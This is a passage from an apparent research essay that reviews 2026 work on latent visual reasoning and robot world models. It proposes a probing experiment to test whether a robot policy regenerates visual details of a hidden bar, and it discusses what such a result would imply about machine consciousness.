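*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether latent tokens depend on the input by comparing them across different pictures and questions in Mirage and two related models, Monet and LVR. Latent tokens at the same position were very similar whatever the input, even across different kinds of task, and they became more alike as the model generated more of them. Ordinary text and image tokens stayed distinct. Mirage's latent tokens differed very little throughout, which is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' conclusion.

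They then overwrote the tokens. Giving Monet the same vector for every latent token in every problem changed its accuracy by +0.5%, −1.0% and −0.7% on three benchmarks. Replacing Mirage's tokens with random noise, matched to their usual mean and spread, also made a negligible difference. The exception was setting the tokens close to zero in the version of Mirage that had completed both stages, which made the model repeat itself. This suggests that the intervention broke something more general than the model's use of visual content.

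In a third test, Li and colleagues wrote 30 new questions about image regions that Monet's tokens were supposed to encode. The model answered 23 correctly when given the picture, but did worse than guessing from the text of the question when given only the tokens. This is the weakest of their results, because the sample is small and a model that normally has a picture may work poorly without one for many reasons.

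Replacing the tokens does no harm, perhaps because the tokens are poor. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) tested this by supplying perfect tokens, computed from the correct helper image. The table gives accuracy on VisCoT, a set of questions whose helper images are crops of the relevant part of the picture.

| Latent tokens supplied | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
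|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62% | 73% | 83% | 83% |
| From the correct helper image | 63% | 77% | 83% | 86% |
| From an unrelated image | 64% | 73% | 82% | 81% |
| None | 60% | 78% | 82% | 83% |

No model scored significantly higher with its own tokens than with every one of the replacements. The last row also casts doubt on the idea that latent tokens help by giving the network more time to compute, since removing the latent steps lowered scores by at most two points.

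Accuracy could miss a small effect, because a model can become less certain of an answer without changing it. Luo, Dugad and colleagues therefore measured the probability that a model gives its original answer in *Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026). They recorded the reasoning of four models on 100 problems each, changed either the latent tokens or the written reasoning, and then measured the probability of the original answer again. For Mirage, they plotted the new log-probability against the old one and fitted a line, which would have a slope of 1 if the change made no difference.

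| Change | Slope, latent tokens changed | Slope, text changed |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Put in the wrong order | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Replaced from another problem | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The answer depended more on the text. This may be partly because written reasoning about a maze can end by listing the correct moves, so deleting the reasoning also deletes the answer. The last row is harder to interpret because lowering every answer's log-probability by the same amount shifts the line without changing its slope.

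### Why models ignore the tokens, and how to stop them

Luo and colleagues blame the training objective. The text loss checks only which words the model predicts, so a network that ignores its latent tokens can score as well as one that uses them. In their notation, the tokens go unused when

I(y; z | q, v, t) ≈ 0,

which means that once the question q, the image v and the preceding text t are known, the latent tokens z provide almost no further information about the output y. The visual loss doesn't prevent this. It makes the tokens resemble image features, but it does not make the rest of the model use them.

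Viveiros and colleagues point to the training data instead. A crop of the picture contains nothing that the picture lacks, so a model doesn't need to use it. They tested this with a setup similar to the covered block, retraining LanteRn on images in which a mask hid the region needed for the answer, while the helper image still showed it.

| Latent tokens supplied | Accuracy, full image | Accuracy, region masked |
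|---|---|---|
| From the correct helper image | 79% | 75% |
| From an unrelated image | 78% | 61% |
| Random noise | 79% | 59% |

When the region was masked, the content of the tokens made a difference of about 15 points. The training method was the same in both columns, so the objective allows a model to ignore latent tokens but does not force it to. A backbone can evidently learn to use visual features of something missing from the picture. However, an encoder had computed those features from a real image of the missing region, so the experiment tested whether the model could use such features, not whether it could generate them.

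A second experiment tested both. Each problem showed a shape made of squares and a rotated copy of it, and the model had to apply the same rotation to a new shape and choose the result from four options. The model was right 86% of the time with tokens from the correct helper image, 33% with its own tokens, and 30% with tokens from an unrelated problem. Guessing would give 25%. A version trained with uninformative placeholders scored 34%. The model had learned to use a picture of the rotation but could hardly produce one.

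To find out what the models produced instead, Viveiros and colleagues compared generated tokens with features of the images they should have matched. This is the closest this literature comes to comparing imagined with observed content. For 300 VisCoT problems, they ranked all 300 correct vectors by similarity to each generated vector. The right vector came first 0.3% of the time for LanteRn, which is chance, and 3.3% of the time for LVR, the best of the four models. LanteRn's generated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with one another, compared with 0.60 for the correct vectors.

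These numbers also show why a high similarity to the right image is poor evidence of imagination. Suppose the correct vectors have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.60 with one another. A model that ignored its input and always output their average direction would have a cosine of about

√0.60 ≈ 0.77

with a typical correct vector. A loss based on cosines rewards this whenever the model cannot predict the particular image. Viveiros and colleagues found another contributing cause, which is that errors accumulate as each generated vector becomes the input for the next. For the covered block, a similarity of 0.77 would mean nothing unless the state resembled this block's features more than those of other blocks.

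Luo and colleagues' remedy, AnchorSim, penalises a model for ignoring its tokens. At each step of the written reasoning, the model makes one prediction with its earlier latent tokens available and another with them masked. The training loss is

L = L(distill) − λ D(with tokens, without tokens),

where D is zero if the two predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. The distillation term keeps the reasoning sensible by pulling the first prediction towards that of a second copy of the model, which has access to the correct answer.

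The penalty made the model's answers depend more on the tokens. Luo and colleagues altered the first block of tokens and let the model continue from there. In a version trained without the penalty, this changed 15% to 17% of answers and did not reduce accuracy. In AnchorSim, it changed 29% to 37% of answers and reduced accuracy by up to 9 points. The two versions were about equally sensitive to changes in the text.

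AnchorSim averaged 62.4% across nine benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for the original Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The version without the penalty averaged 59.7%, so the penalty added only 2.7 of the 13.5 points gained. Two benchmarks account for almost 10 of those 13.5 points, and the training data included examples from both.

The remedy does not make the tokens visual either. Luo and colleagues define a token's content as information that depends on the image and bears on the answer, and they do not require that anyone can decode it. A vector that encoded "turn left" could satisfy the penalty as well as one that encoded the layout of the maze. *See2Think* (2026) found a related gap in models that work with visible intermediate images. Corrupting an image could strongly affect a decision even though the intact image had helped little.

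### Pictures as intermediate steps

Unified multimodal models generate images as well as text, so they can draw a scene instead of keeping it in a few vectors. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) describes a typical procedure for a maze, in which the model predicts one move, generates a picture of the maze after that move, and then predicts the next move. If the new picture passes through the visual encoder, all of the early visual layers run again without camera input. But as with the generated images in π0.7, the step that resembles imagining happens in the image generator.

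Zeller and colleagues tested whether generating pictures helps models solve puzzles. They used five kinds of puzzle, each with five levels of difficulty, and 30 problems per level. In one, Rush Hour, the model has to get a red car out of a crowded car park by moving other vehicles. The vehicles stand at odd angles so that a simple grid cannot describe their positions. The versions of Gemini 3 and Gemini 2.5 that draw pictures often did worse than the versions that reason only in text. Two video generators never did better than chance.

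The researchers also trained a larger Qwen2.5-VL on Rush Hour with the Mirage method. It beat the text-only models on the second and third levels but was near chance on the fifth. Text-only training on the same examples worked nearly as well.

Poor drawing was one cause of the failures. Errors built up from picture to picture, and supplying correct pictures raised scores. Even so, on most of the puzzles, the models made little use of pictures that were entirely correct. Lack of reasoning ability does not explain this, because Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people on Rush Hour when they received exact coordinates as text. (The human standard came from five PhD students, two of whom were authors of the study.)

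These models date from 2025, and newer results are mixed. *Representing the Unseen* (2026) gave GPT-6.1-sol an estimated image of a viewpoint it had not been shown. Its accuracy in finding the direction of the nearest obstacle rose from 38.2% to 45.5%, but its accuracy in finding open space fell from 60.4% to 52.7%. Also giving it a panorama raised the two scores to 60.0% and 70.3%, so the kind of picture matters. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) is more favourable to generated images in general, arguing that they are more informative than text and draw on different prior knowledge. That is a reason to expect them to help with some tasks, but a model could still fail to use them.

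A model that cannot reason well with its pictures may still have visual information that it cannot put into words. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports that leading unified models could draw near-perfect copies of famous film artwork but confused crucial details when asked to describe the same artwork in writing. It also reports the same split in controlled experiments with artificial data across several architectures.

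This is the best evidence so far against the view that such models store only verbal descriptions. If a model kept only a written description of a film poster, its drawing could not reliably get right the details that its description gets wrong. But the models learned these images during training and stored them in their weights, whereas the covered block appears only once, for a few seconds. Good drawings also do not show that the layers that process input images were involved, because some unified models use different networks to process and draw images.

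### Robots that predict what they will see

Generating visual content is useful to a robot because it can choose a movement by predicting the result. π0.7 generates images for this purpose. A researcher could compare the encoder's features for a generated picture of the uncovered block with its features for a photograph taken after someone lifts the cup. A match in tilt and shade would show only that the separate image generator had preserved those details while the block was covered.

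*V-JEPA 2*, by Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), leaves out the picture. Its encoder learned from video by predicting the features of hidden parts of a clip. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a second network, the predictor, on recordings of a robot arm. In simplified form, it computes

ẑ(t+1) = P(z(t), a(t)), with z(t) = E(image at time t),

where a(t) is the movement and ẑ(t+1) is the predicted grid of features for the next image. Training compares ẑ(t+1) with the features that the encoder computes from the real next image. To act, the robot searches for movements whose predicted features come closest to those of a picture of the goal.

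The predictor starts from the encoder's output, so the early visual layers do not run again for the prediction. The predicted features have the same format as observed ones, with each feature standing for a place on the same image grid. A probe trained on visible blocks can therefore be applied directly to a predicted view, which makes cross-decoding straightforward. The grid also avoids the averaging that removes spatial detail from Mirage's tokens. The neglect found in latent-token models is less of a worry here, because the robot chooses its movements by comparing these predictions with the goal.

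Some robot policies from 2026 predict video frames before or alongside their actions. Video generators usually work on compressed frames, and the same compressor processes the observed frames, so predicted and observed content again share a format. However, a compressor learns to reproduce pixels, so its features may differ greatly from those a VLA's encoder passes to the backbone. If the policy also has a separate encoder for perception, similarity between predicted and observed compressed frames would provide little evidence about that encoder.

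*ReconVLA* (2025) uses visual generation only as a training signal. While the model learns to act, an added network reconstructs the image region containing the target object from the backbone's visual outputs. This trains the backbone to keep the object's appearance, which an action loss alone may not do. *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) similarly argues for training a unified model on intermediate perceptual predictions, which may strengthen its internal spatial representations. But ReconVLA reconstructs an object that is in view. Its method could make a VLA easier to test by preserving the block's tilt and shade in the backbone, without teaching the model to restore them once the block is covered.

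Feature predictors such as V-JEPA 2 are the strongest candidates for a test because they generate states in the encoder's own feature space. Training rewards them for matching predicted features to observed ones, so a general resemblance between the two would be unremarkable. A test is informative only when the prediction has to include a detail of this particular block. While the cup covers the block, an accurate prediction of the next image usually shows only the cup. The block's features should appear only if the predicted movement lifts the cup, and the predicted tilt can be right only if the input still contains some trace of the block from before it was covered. V-JEPA 2's robot planner takes its goals as pictures, so testing it cannot show whether an instruction in words would produce the same features.

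## An experiment to tell reactivation from labelling

Nobody appears to have published a test for reactivation on a VLA. The nearest experiment used vision-language models that answer questions. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed models a plain grey image and added a direction for an object, such as a pizza, to their activations. They then asked each model what it saw and whether anyone had injected a thought into it. When they added a direction computed from pictures to the image tokens of Gemma 3 27B, at layer 21 of 62, the model reported seeing the object in 47% of trials and never reported an injected thought. A state at the image tokens can therefore act like visual input even when it didn't come from an image.

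However, the researchers inserted that state themselves, and it specified only a kind of object, not its tilt or position. In a smaller test, the model wrote a fixed sentence about a picture after being told either to imagine some other object or not to think about it. For 85% to 93% of objects, the states in layers 37 to 53 were closer to the object's visual direction when the model was told to imagine the object than when it was told not to think about it. But the researchers measured this at the words of the sentence, where a label is at least as likely as a visual state. A test on a robot has to examine the image tokens and look for details that no word in the trial supplies.

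### The bar, the box and the instructions

π0.5 is a suitable model because outsiders can record and edit its activations and its attention mask lets the instruction reach the image tokens. A simulator is the best place to start, since it can repeat a picture exactly.

Existing benchmarks provide much of what a laboratory needs for this experiment. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev et al., 2026) has 90 simulated tasks, and 80 of them hide something that the robot later has to act on. In one task from *RoboMME* (2026), the robot watches a video of red, green and blue cubes under containers and then picks up the container hiding the colour named in the instruction. A robot can solve such tasks by storing a label like "green, left", so the experiment has to hide details too fine for such a label to capture.

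The experiment also needs higher-resolution images than those in MIKASA-Robo-VLA, which are 128 pixels wide. If the view is 80 centimetres across, a 4-centimetre block covers about 6 pixels in those images, and turning it by 10 degrees moves its ends by about half a pixel. In a 224-pixel-wide image of the same view, a 12-centimetre bar covers 34 pixels, and the same turn moves its ends by about 3 pixels. The experiment therefore uses a bar instead of the block, and a box large enough to hide the bar instead of the cup.

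The bar has eight possible tilts, from 10 to 80 degrees in steps of 10, all of which count as "tilted to the right". It can be in eight positions a few centimetres apart, all "near the middle", and in eight shades that people would call red. Using every combination once gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trials per condition, in which neither position nor shade predicts the tilt. A plan for the grasp doesn't depend on the shade, so varying the shade helps to rule out such a plan.

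| Condition | What the cameras show | What the instruction supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | the bar on the table | no detail of the bar |
| Covered | a closed box, some seconds after the bar was in view | no detail of the bar |
| Described | a closed box | tilt, position and shade in words |
| Imagined | an empty table | a made-up name for one particular bar |
| Blank camera | uniform grey | the description or the name |
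| Irrelevant scene | a kitchen shelf | the description or the name |

Within each unseen condition, each camera's image has to be identical, pixel for pixel, in all 512 trials. The arm also has to return to the same pose, because π0.5 receives its joint positions as text. The researcher supplies the subtask text, because text generated by the model could contain information about the bar. In a further set of trials, the box closes over an empty table, which shows what a probe outputs when there was never a bar.

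The imagined condition needs made-up names for the bars. If the instruction is just "imagine a red bar", the researcher doesn't know which tilt to look for, but specifying the tilt would put it in the prompt. The researcher can avoid both problems by first training the model on pictures of particular bars with names such as "dax" and "wug". "Imagine the dax" then identifies a tilt without describing it, much as the digits 1 and 2 did in Weber and colleagues' memory experiment. A robot policy may not respond to the word "imagine" at all, so some trials should use an instruction that requires the robot to use the tilt, such as "turn the gripper to match the dax".

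The covered condition requires memory, which π0.5 lacks. Cherepanov and colleagues fine-tuned it on 14 of their tasks without giving it any earlier images, and it succeeded in 21% of attempts on average. Models with a visual memory do much better. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports 74% on five tasks from the older version of the benchmark, and *MemoryVLA* (2025) reports a gain of 41 points on a shell game, but persistence alone could explain both results.

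The laboratory therefore needs two versions of π0.5. The released version is a negative control in the covered condition. The second version is trained on tasks with hidden objects and has a small recurrent memory, made up of a few vectors that it updates at each control step and carries forward.

### From the visible bar to the hidden one

With the bar in view, the researcher first trains linear probes for tilt, position and shade on the patch features and on the image tokens of every backbone layer, keeping the patches separate. A stage where the probes fail, or do no better than on a copy of the model with random weights, cannot provide evidence about hidden bars. The researcher can also measure modulation in this condition by changing the instruction while keeping the picture fixed. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a similar control for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that changed only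 the object named in the instruction and kept the scene and the robot's starting state the same.

For each unseen condition, the researcher then subtracts that condition's average state and applies the same probes layer by layer. If the probes fail, the state may be a weaker copy of the one produced by seeing, or it may use a different code. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain activity, describes the same ambiguity in people. It mentions that a decoder trained on imagery can decode imagery from V1 in people with aphantasia, but that decoders don't transfer between imagery and perception, which suggests a changed code more than a weak signal.

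Training a second probe on the unseen trials separates the two explanations. If the first probe scores visible tilts from −1 to 1 and covered ones from −0.2 to 0.2 in the same order, the signal is weak, and multiplying the scores by five restores it. If the second probe succeeds while the first fails however its scores are rescaled, the model has kept the tilt in some other form, which shows memory but is not evidence of reactivation. The review also reports that simple linear decoders carried over from seen to imagined images better than complex ones, which is another reason to keep the probes linear.

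Next, the researcher removes the label. Every trial in the covered condition has the same text, so the only descriptions to remove are those the network might have computed itself, such as "slightly tilted" for 10 to 40 degrees and "steeply tilted" for 50 to 80. The researcher subtracts the average state for each description and decodes what remains.

Subtracting everything the text predicts would leave nothing in the described condition, because the picture is fixed and the text determines every state in the network. The researcher can instead give the same sentences to a text-only language model and use four of the tilts to fit a linear map from its states to the VLA's states for visible bars. The map then predicts the patterns for the other four tilts. The VLA's image tokens in the described condition should resemble the actual visible patterns more closely than these predictions do. If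 they don't, ordinary knowledge of what "turned 40 degrees" means could explain the match.

The wording given to the text-only model may not matter much. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that asking four language models to imagine seeing an object, rather than to tell about it, barely changed how well they matched vision models. Wang and colleagues' results were more favourable to "see" prompts, so it would be sensible to run both wordings. For the made-up names, the comparison is a copy of the VLA that learned them from written descriptions, without pictures.

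To exclude persistence, the researcher deletes all stored frames, image tokens, keys and values, leaving only the recurrent memory. The model then processes the picture of the closed box from the beginning. The researcher also checks whether the memory's vectors already resemble the image tokens of the visible bar, because attention could then copy the old pattern back. If only the new image tokens resemble those of the visible bar, the network has generated the pattern again.

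Finally, the researcher copies image tokens from an unseen trial into a run with a different picture and watches the gripper. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) provides a convenient score,

E = ⟨patched − original, reference − original⟩ / ‖reference − original‖²,

where each term is a path of the robot's hand. E is 0 if the patch has no effect in the expected direction and 1 if it moves the hand all the way to the reference. The same formula works for the angle of the wrist. Suppose a visible bar is tilted by 20 degrees and the patch comes from a trial with a hidden bar at 60. If the wrist turns to 32 degrees, E is (32 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.3.

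In π0.5, patches should go into backbone layers before 14 because, according to the same paper, the action expert receives most of the relevant information from layers 14 to 16. A version whose action expert could attend only to those layers succeeded in 67 of 100 trials on a real robot, compared with 64 for the original.

Researchers can also test this without patching, by using a faint object. They show the robot a bar with so little contrast that it reaches for it only half the time, and tell it to imagine the dax while looking for a bar. If the robot detects faint bars more often when their tilt matches the dax, the imagined content has affected how it processes a real picture. Bars with other tilts control for a general readiness to reach. This is close to Dijkstra and Fleming's experiment with faint stripes, but a laboratory can run it thousands of times on the same robot.

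### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how accurately a probe might read the eight tilts from the image tokens of one backbone layer under four explanations. Guessing would give 12.5%. The last row gives E for the wrist after patching in the states from the previous row.

| Measurement (invented results) | Label | Persistence | Modulation | Reactivation |
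|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar visible, neutral instruction | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Bar visible, instruction about its tilt | 80% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Bar covered, probe trained on visible bars | 25% | 65% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Label and text removed | 12.5% | 55% | 12.5% | 32% |
| Stored image tokens cleared as well | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 30% |
| E after patching | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The label gives 25% accuracy because "slightly tilted" leaves four possible tilts to guess among. Accuracy falls to chance once the researcher subtracts the average for each description. The old pattern in the persistence column survives this subtraction but disappears when the researcher clears the stored tokens. Modulation strengthens the tilt signal while the bar is in view, but there is no signal to strengthen once the box closes.

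An average of 64 out of 512 guesses would be right, with a standard deviation of about 7.5. An accuracy of 30% means about 154 right answers, which is 12 standard deviations above the average for guessing, so luck in a single test could not explain it. But 18 layers, five unseen conditions and three properties make 270 tests, and about 13 or 14 would pass a 5% threshold by luck even if the network retained nothing. The laboratory should choose the layer on one half of the trials and report the result on the other half.

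Real results will probably be mixed. If clearing the stored tokens lowered accuracy from 60% to 30%, persistence would explain part of the original result and regeneration would explain the rest. If accuracy in the covered condition recovered for the tilt but stayed at chance for the shade, the most likely explanation would be a plan for the grasp.

### What to expect from each design

If a VLA's image encoder does not receive the instruction, the fixed-image argument implies that decoding accuracy from the patch features must be at chance in every unseen condition. The same prediction applies to the image tokens of MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, two open models whose image positions cannot attend to the instruction. The image positions in π0.5 can attend to it. In the *Causal Analysis* experiments, π0.5 kept some of the spatial information for its reach at the image tokens, while MolmoAct2 kept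 it at text positions after the instruction. A description of the hidden bar might therefore leave a readable trace at π0.5's image tokens. That trace probably would not match the pattern of a visible bar, because nothing in the model's training rewards such a match.

An encoder that takes words as input could respond to the instruction even with a blank camera. But FiLM changes every patch in the same way, and SteerViT learned only to mark objects that are in the picture, so both would probably have some success with shade and almost none with tilt. In the covered condition they should perform at chance, unless a memory also feeds into the encoder.

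Policies that predict frames have the best chance of a positive result. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes one that predicts the video of each stretch of movement along with the actions, and researchers can turn its predictions into pictures every time it replans. *LIBERO-Occ* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents another, which generates the wrist camera's view before it acts. When other objects partly hid what the robot needed, π0.5's success rate fell from 90.0% to 40.6%. The view-generating policy reached 65.1%, and 74.0% when it received the real wrist view instead.

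The real view can replace the generated view, so the two share a format, which suits cross-decoding. But the benchmark excludes scenes in which the target is almost invisible, so the policy can extrapolate from a visible edge. A bar in a closed box has no visible edge, so a policy without memory could at best generate a typical bar, and a probe for the real bar's tilt would perform at chance.

*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 directly on hidden objects, using rendered scenes in which a box closes over a ball. A probe decoded the box's contents from the encoder, which receives the earlier frames of the clip, with 91% to 100% accuracy for 3.5 seconds. The same probe found the ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs about half a second after the box closed, and in none after that. The predictor did not regenerate the ball from the information that persisted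 in the encoder.

Training only the predictor for 3,000 steps on synthetic containers raised the share of scenes in which its prediction was closer to "ball present" than to "ball absent" from 5% to 100%. The share stayed at zero in two control conditions. The released models would therefore probably fail the covered-bar test, but a retrained one might correctly predict that the bar is there. It is unknown whether it would also restore the bar's tilt, and Xie and Alanwar did not test the version of V-JEPA 2 that plans robot movements.

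### Objections to the design

One could object that the experiment looks too early in the network. In people, early visual cortex may take part in imagery only when the image is detailed, and a robot's equivalent of imagery might appear in a middle layer. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' results partly support this. Adding visual directions in layers 5 to 21 made Gemma report an object, but adding them at the projector's output had no effect at the strengths tested. The design addresses this by probing every layer and judging a state by its content. If the tilt returned only in a late layer, it would still be a sensory-level state, although a sceptic could fairly say that it resembles spatial reasoning more than seeing.

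A more serious objection is that training on captions makes a network represent words and pictures more similarly, so a probe could transfer from visible to described bars because the network represents the word "red" and a red patch in similar ways. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) reports this kind of similarity in Gemma 3 4B. Researchers took the state that a word produces in a given layer and computed an image that would produce a similar state. Another model could recognise what some of these images showed, even when the state came from the first layer.

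The shared code seems to be incomplete. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added directions derived from text to image tokens in the larger Gemma model, but this never made the model report the corresponding object, at any layer or strength. At layer 13, the text direction closest to a visual direction belonged to the same object in only 4% of cases, compared with 67% at layer 53.

A laboratory could also repeat the experiment with an encoder that never learned from captions. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) reports that classifier transfer between photographs and images of written words stayed near the baseline for DINO and MAE, which learn from images alone. This control covers only the encoder, because the backbone still learns from text and can develop its own common code for images and words. A better safeguard is to test with content that captions rarely distinguish, such as a bar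 at 40 degrees and one at 50.

Patched states may also be unnatural, in which case the robot's response would tell us little about how it normally works. The design reduces this risk by copying whole grids from real runs instead of adding artificial directions. Grant and colleagues provide some evidence that such copies work. When they copied backbone activations from a run with the right instruction into one with an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate on one set of tasks rose from 6% to 80%. The researcher should still measure how far each patched state lies from natural ones, and patch in random vectors and states from other tilts for comparison. The faint-bar test avoids this problem, so a result that also appears there deserves more confidence.

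A patch that has no effect is hard to interpret. *STAGE* (2026) reports a preliminary test on OpenVLA in which copying states at layer 16 moved the action towards the other target in only 37 of 100 cases, although a probe could read the target from those states. The paper does not conclude that the network ignores the information, and an ineffective patch of a hidden bar's tilt would not justify that conclusion either.

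### What a positive result would mean for machine experience

The hidden bar's tilt and shade might return at the image tokens, persist under every control and change how the robot responds to a faint bar. Whether such a result bears on experience would still depend on one's theory of consciousness.

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues have proposed a way to assess AI systems for consciousness without settling on one theory. They take several scientific theories of consciousness, identify the features that matter according to each, and check whether an AI system has them. Each feature is an indicator, which makes consciousness more likely but doesn't prove it. The method assumes that the right kind of computation could be enough for consciousness. Three of the indicators are relevant to the hidden bar.

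Recurrent processing means that the system's perceptual part feeds its output back into itself. A positive result would provide little evidence of this in π0.5, whose encoder processes each image once. The version with a recurrent memory has a loop, but it runs through the whole model and does not change the encoder. The experiment is much better suited to testing for generative or top-down perception, because it tests whether something other than the current image can produce perceptual content.

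Reality monitoring, the ability to tell perceived content from internally generated content, would need a further test. *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy* (Luo, Gao and Deng, 2025) describes theories on which a sensory state becomes conscious only after a higher-order process judges whether it reflects the world, comes from imagination or is noise. On these theories, a pattern that returned at the image tokens could contribute to experience, but would not be conscious without such a judgement.

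Current vision-language models do badly at this. Gemma identified an injected thought in 35% of trials with a grey image, but in only 3% when an unrelated object was in view. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added an object's visual direction to the image tokens of real photographs and asked for an ordinary caption, 87% of the captions mentioned the absent object. People also sometimes mistake imagination for reality, so errors alone don't rule out monitoring. But a robot that always treated the returned bar as a real one would lack what these theories require.

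Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, defend a different functional account, in which being conscious of something means that the information has entered a global workspace, where it becomes available for report, reasoning and flexible control. Their commentary responds to Anthropic research that found a small set of internal directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, called the J-space, that represent what the model is ready to put into words. These directions account for less than 10% of the variance in any layer, yet many other processes in the model use them.

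On this account, it would not be enough for the bar's tilt to return at the image tokens, because much of what a brain or a network processes never enters the workspace. The researcher would have to show that the robot can report the tilt, retain it and use it for an unfamiliar purpose. Dehaene and Naccache suggest showing a multimodal model an image at increasing contrast and checking whether the workspace switches on abruptly at some point while earlier layers respond gradually. A laboratory could do the same with a patched state, increasing its strength instead of the contrast.

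They also list differences between Claude and conscious animals, including that Claude has almost no self-sustaining activity and lacks a body, lasting episodic memory, and signals of pleasure or pain. A robot has a body, and the version of π0.5 with a recurrent memory would retain some information for a while. But the robot has no signals of pleasure or pain, and a few memory vectors fall far short of episodic memory.

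On other views, performing the right functions is not enough for consciousness. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical causal structure of a system, so the same program could be conscious on one kind of hardware and not on another. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer simulating a mind need not have one, just as a computer simulating a storm need not be wet. If a view of this kind is right, the experiment could show that a robot represents a hidden bar in visual detail, but this would not help settle whether the robot has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache reply that the intuition that a functional explanation leaves something out will weaken as science explains how conscious information is processed. This is a prediction, and someone who finds the intuition compelling need not accept it in advance.

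It would be just as hard to draw a conclusion about consciousness from a negative result. Under the workspace account, the contents of consciousness can be abstract, so keeping only the words "red bar, steeply tilted", without a picture, would not rule out consciousness in a robot. People with aphantasia remember and reason about things they cannot picture, and they are still considered conscious.
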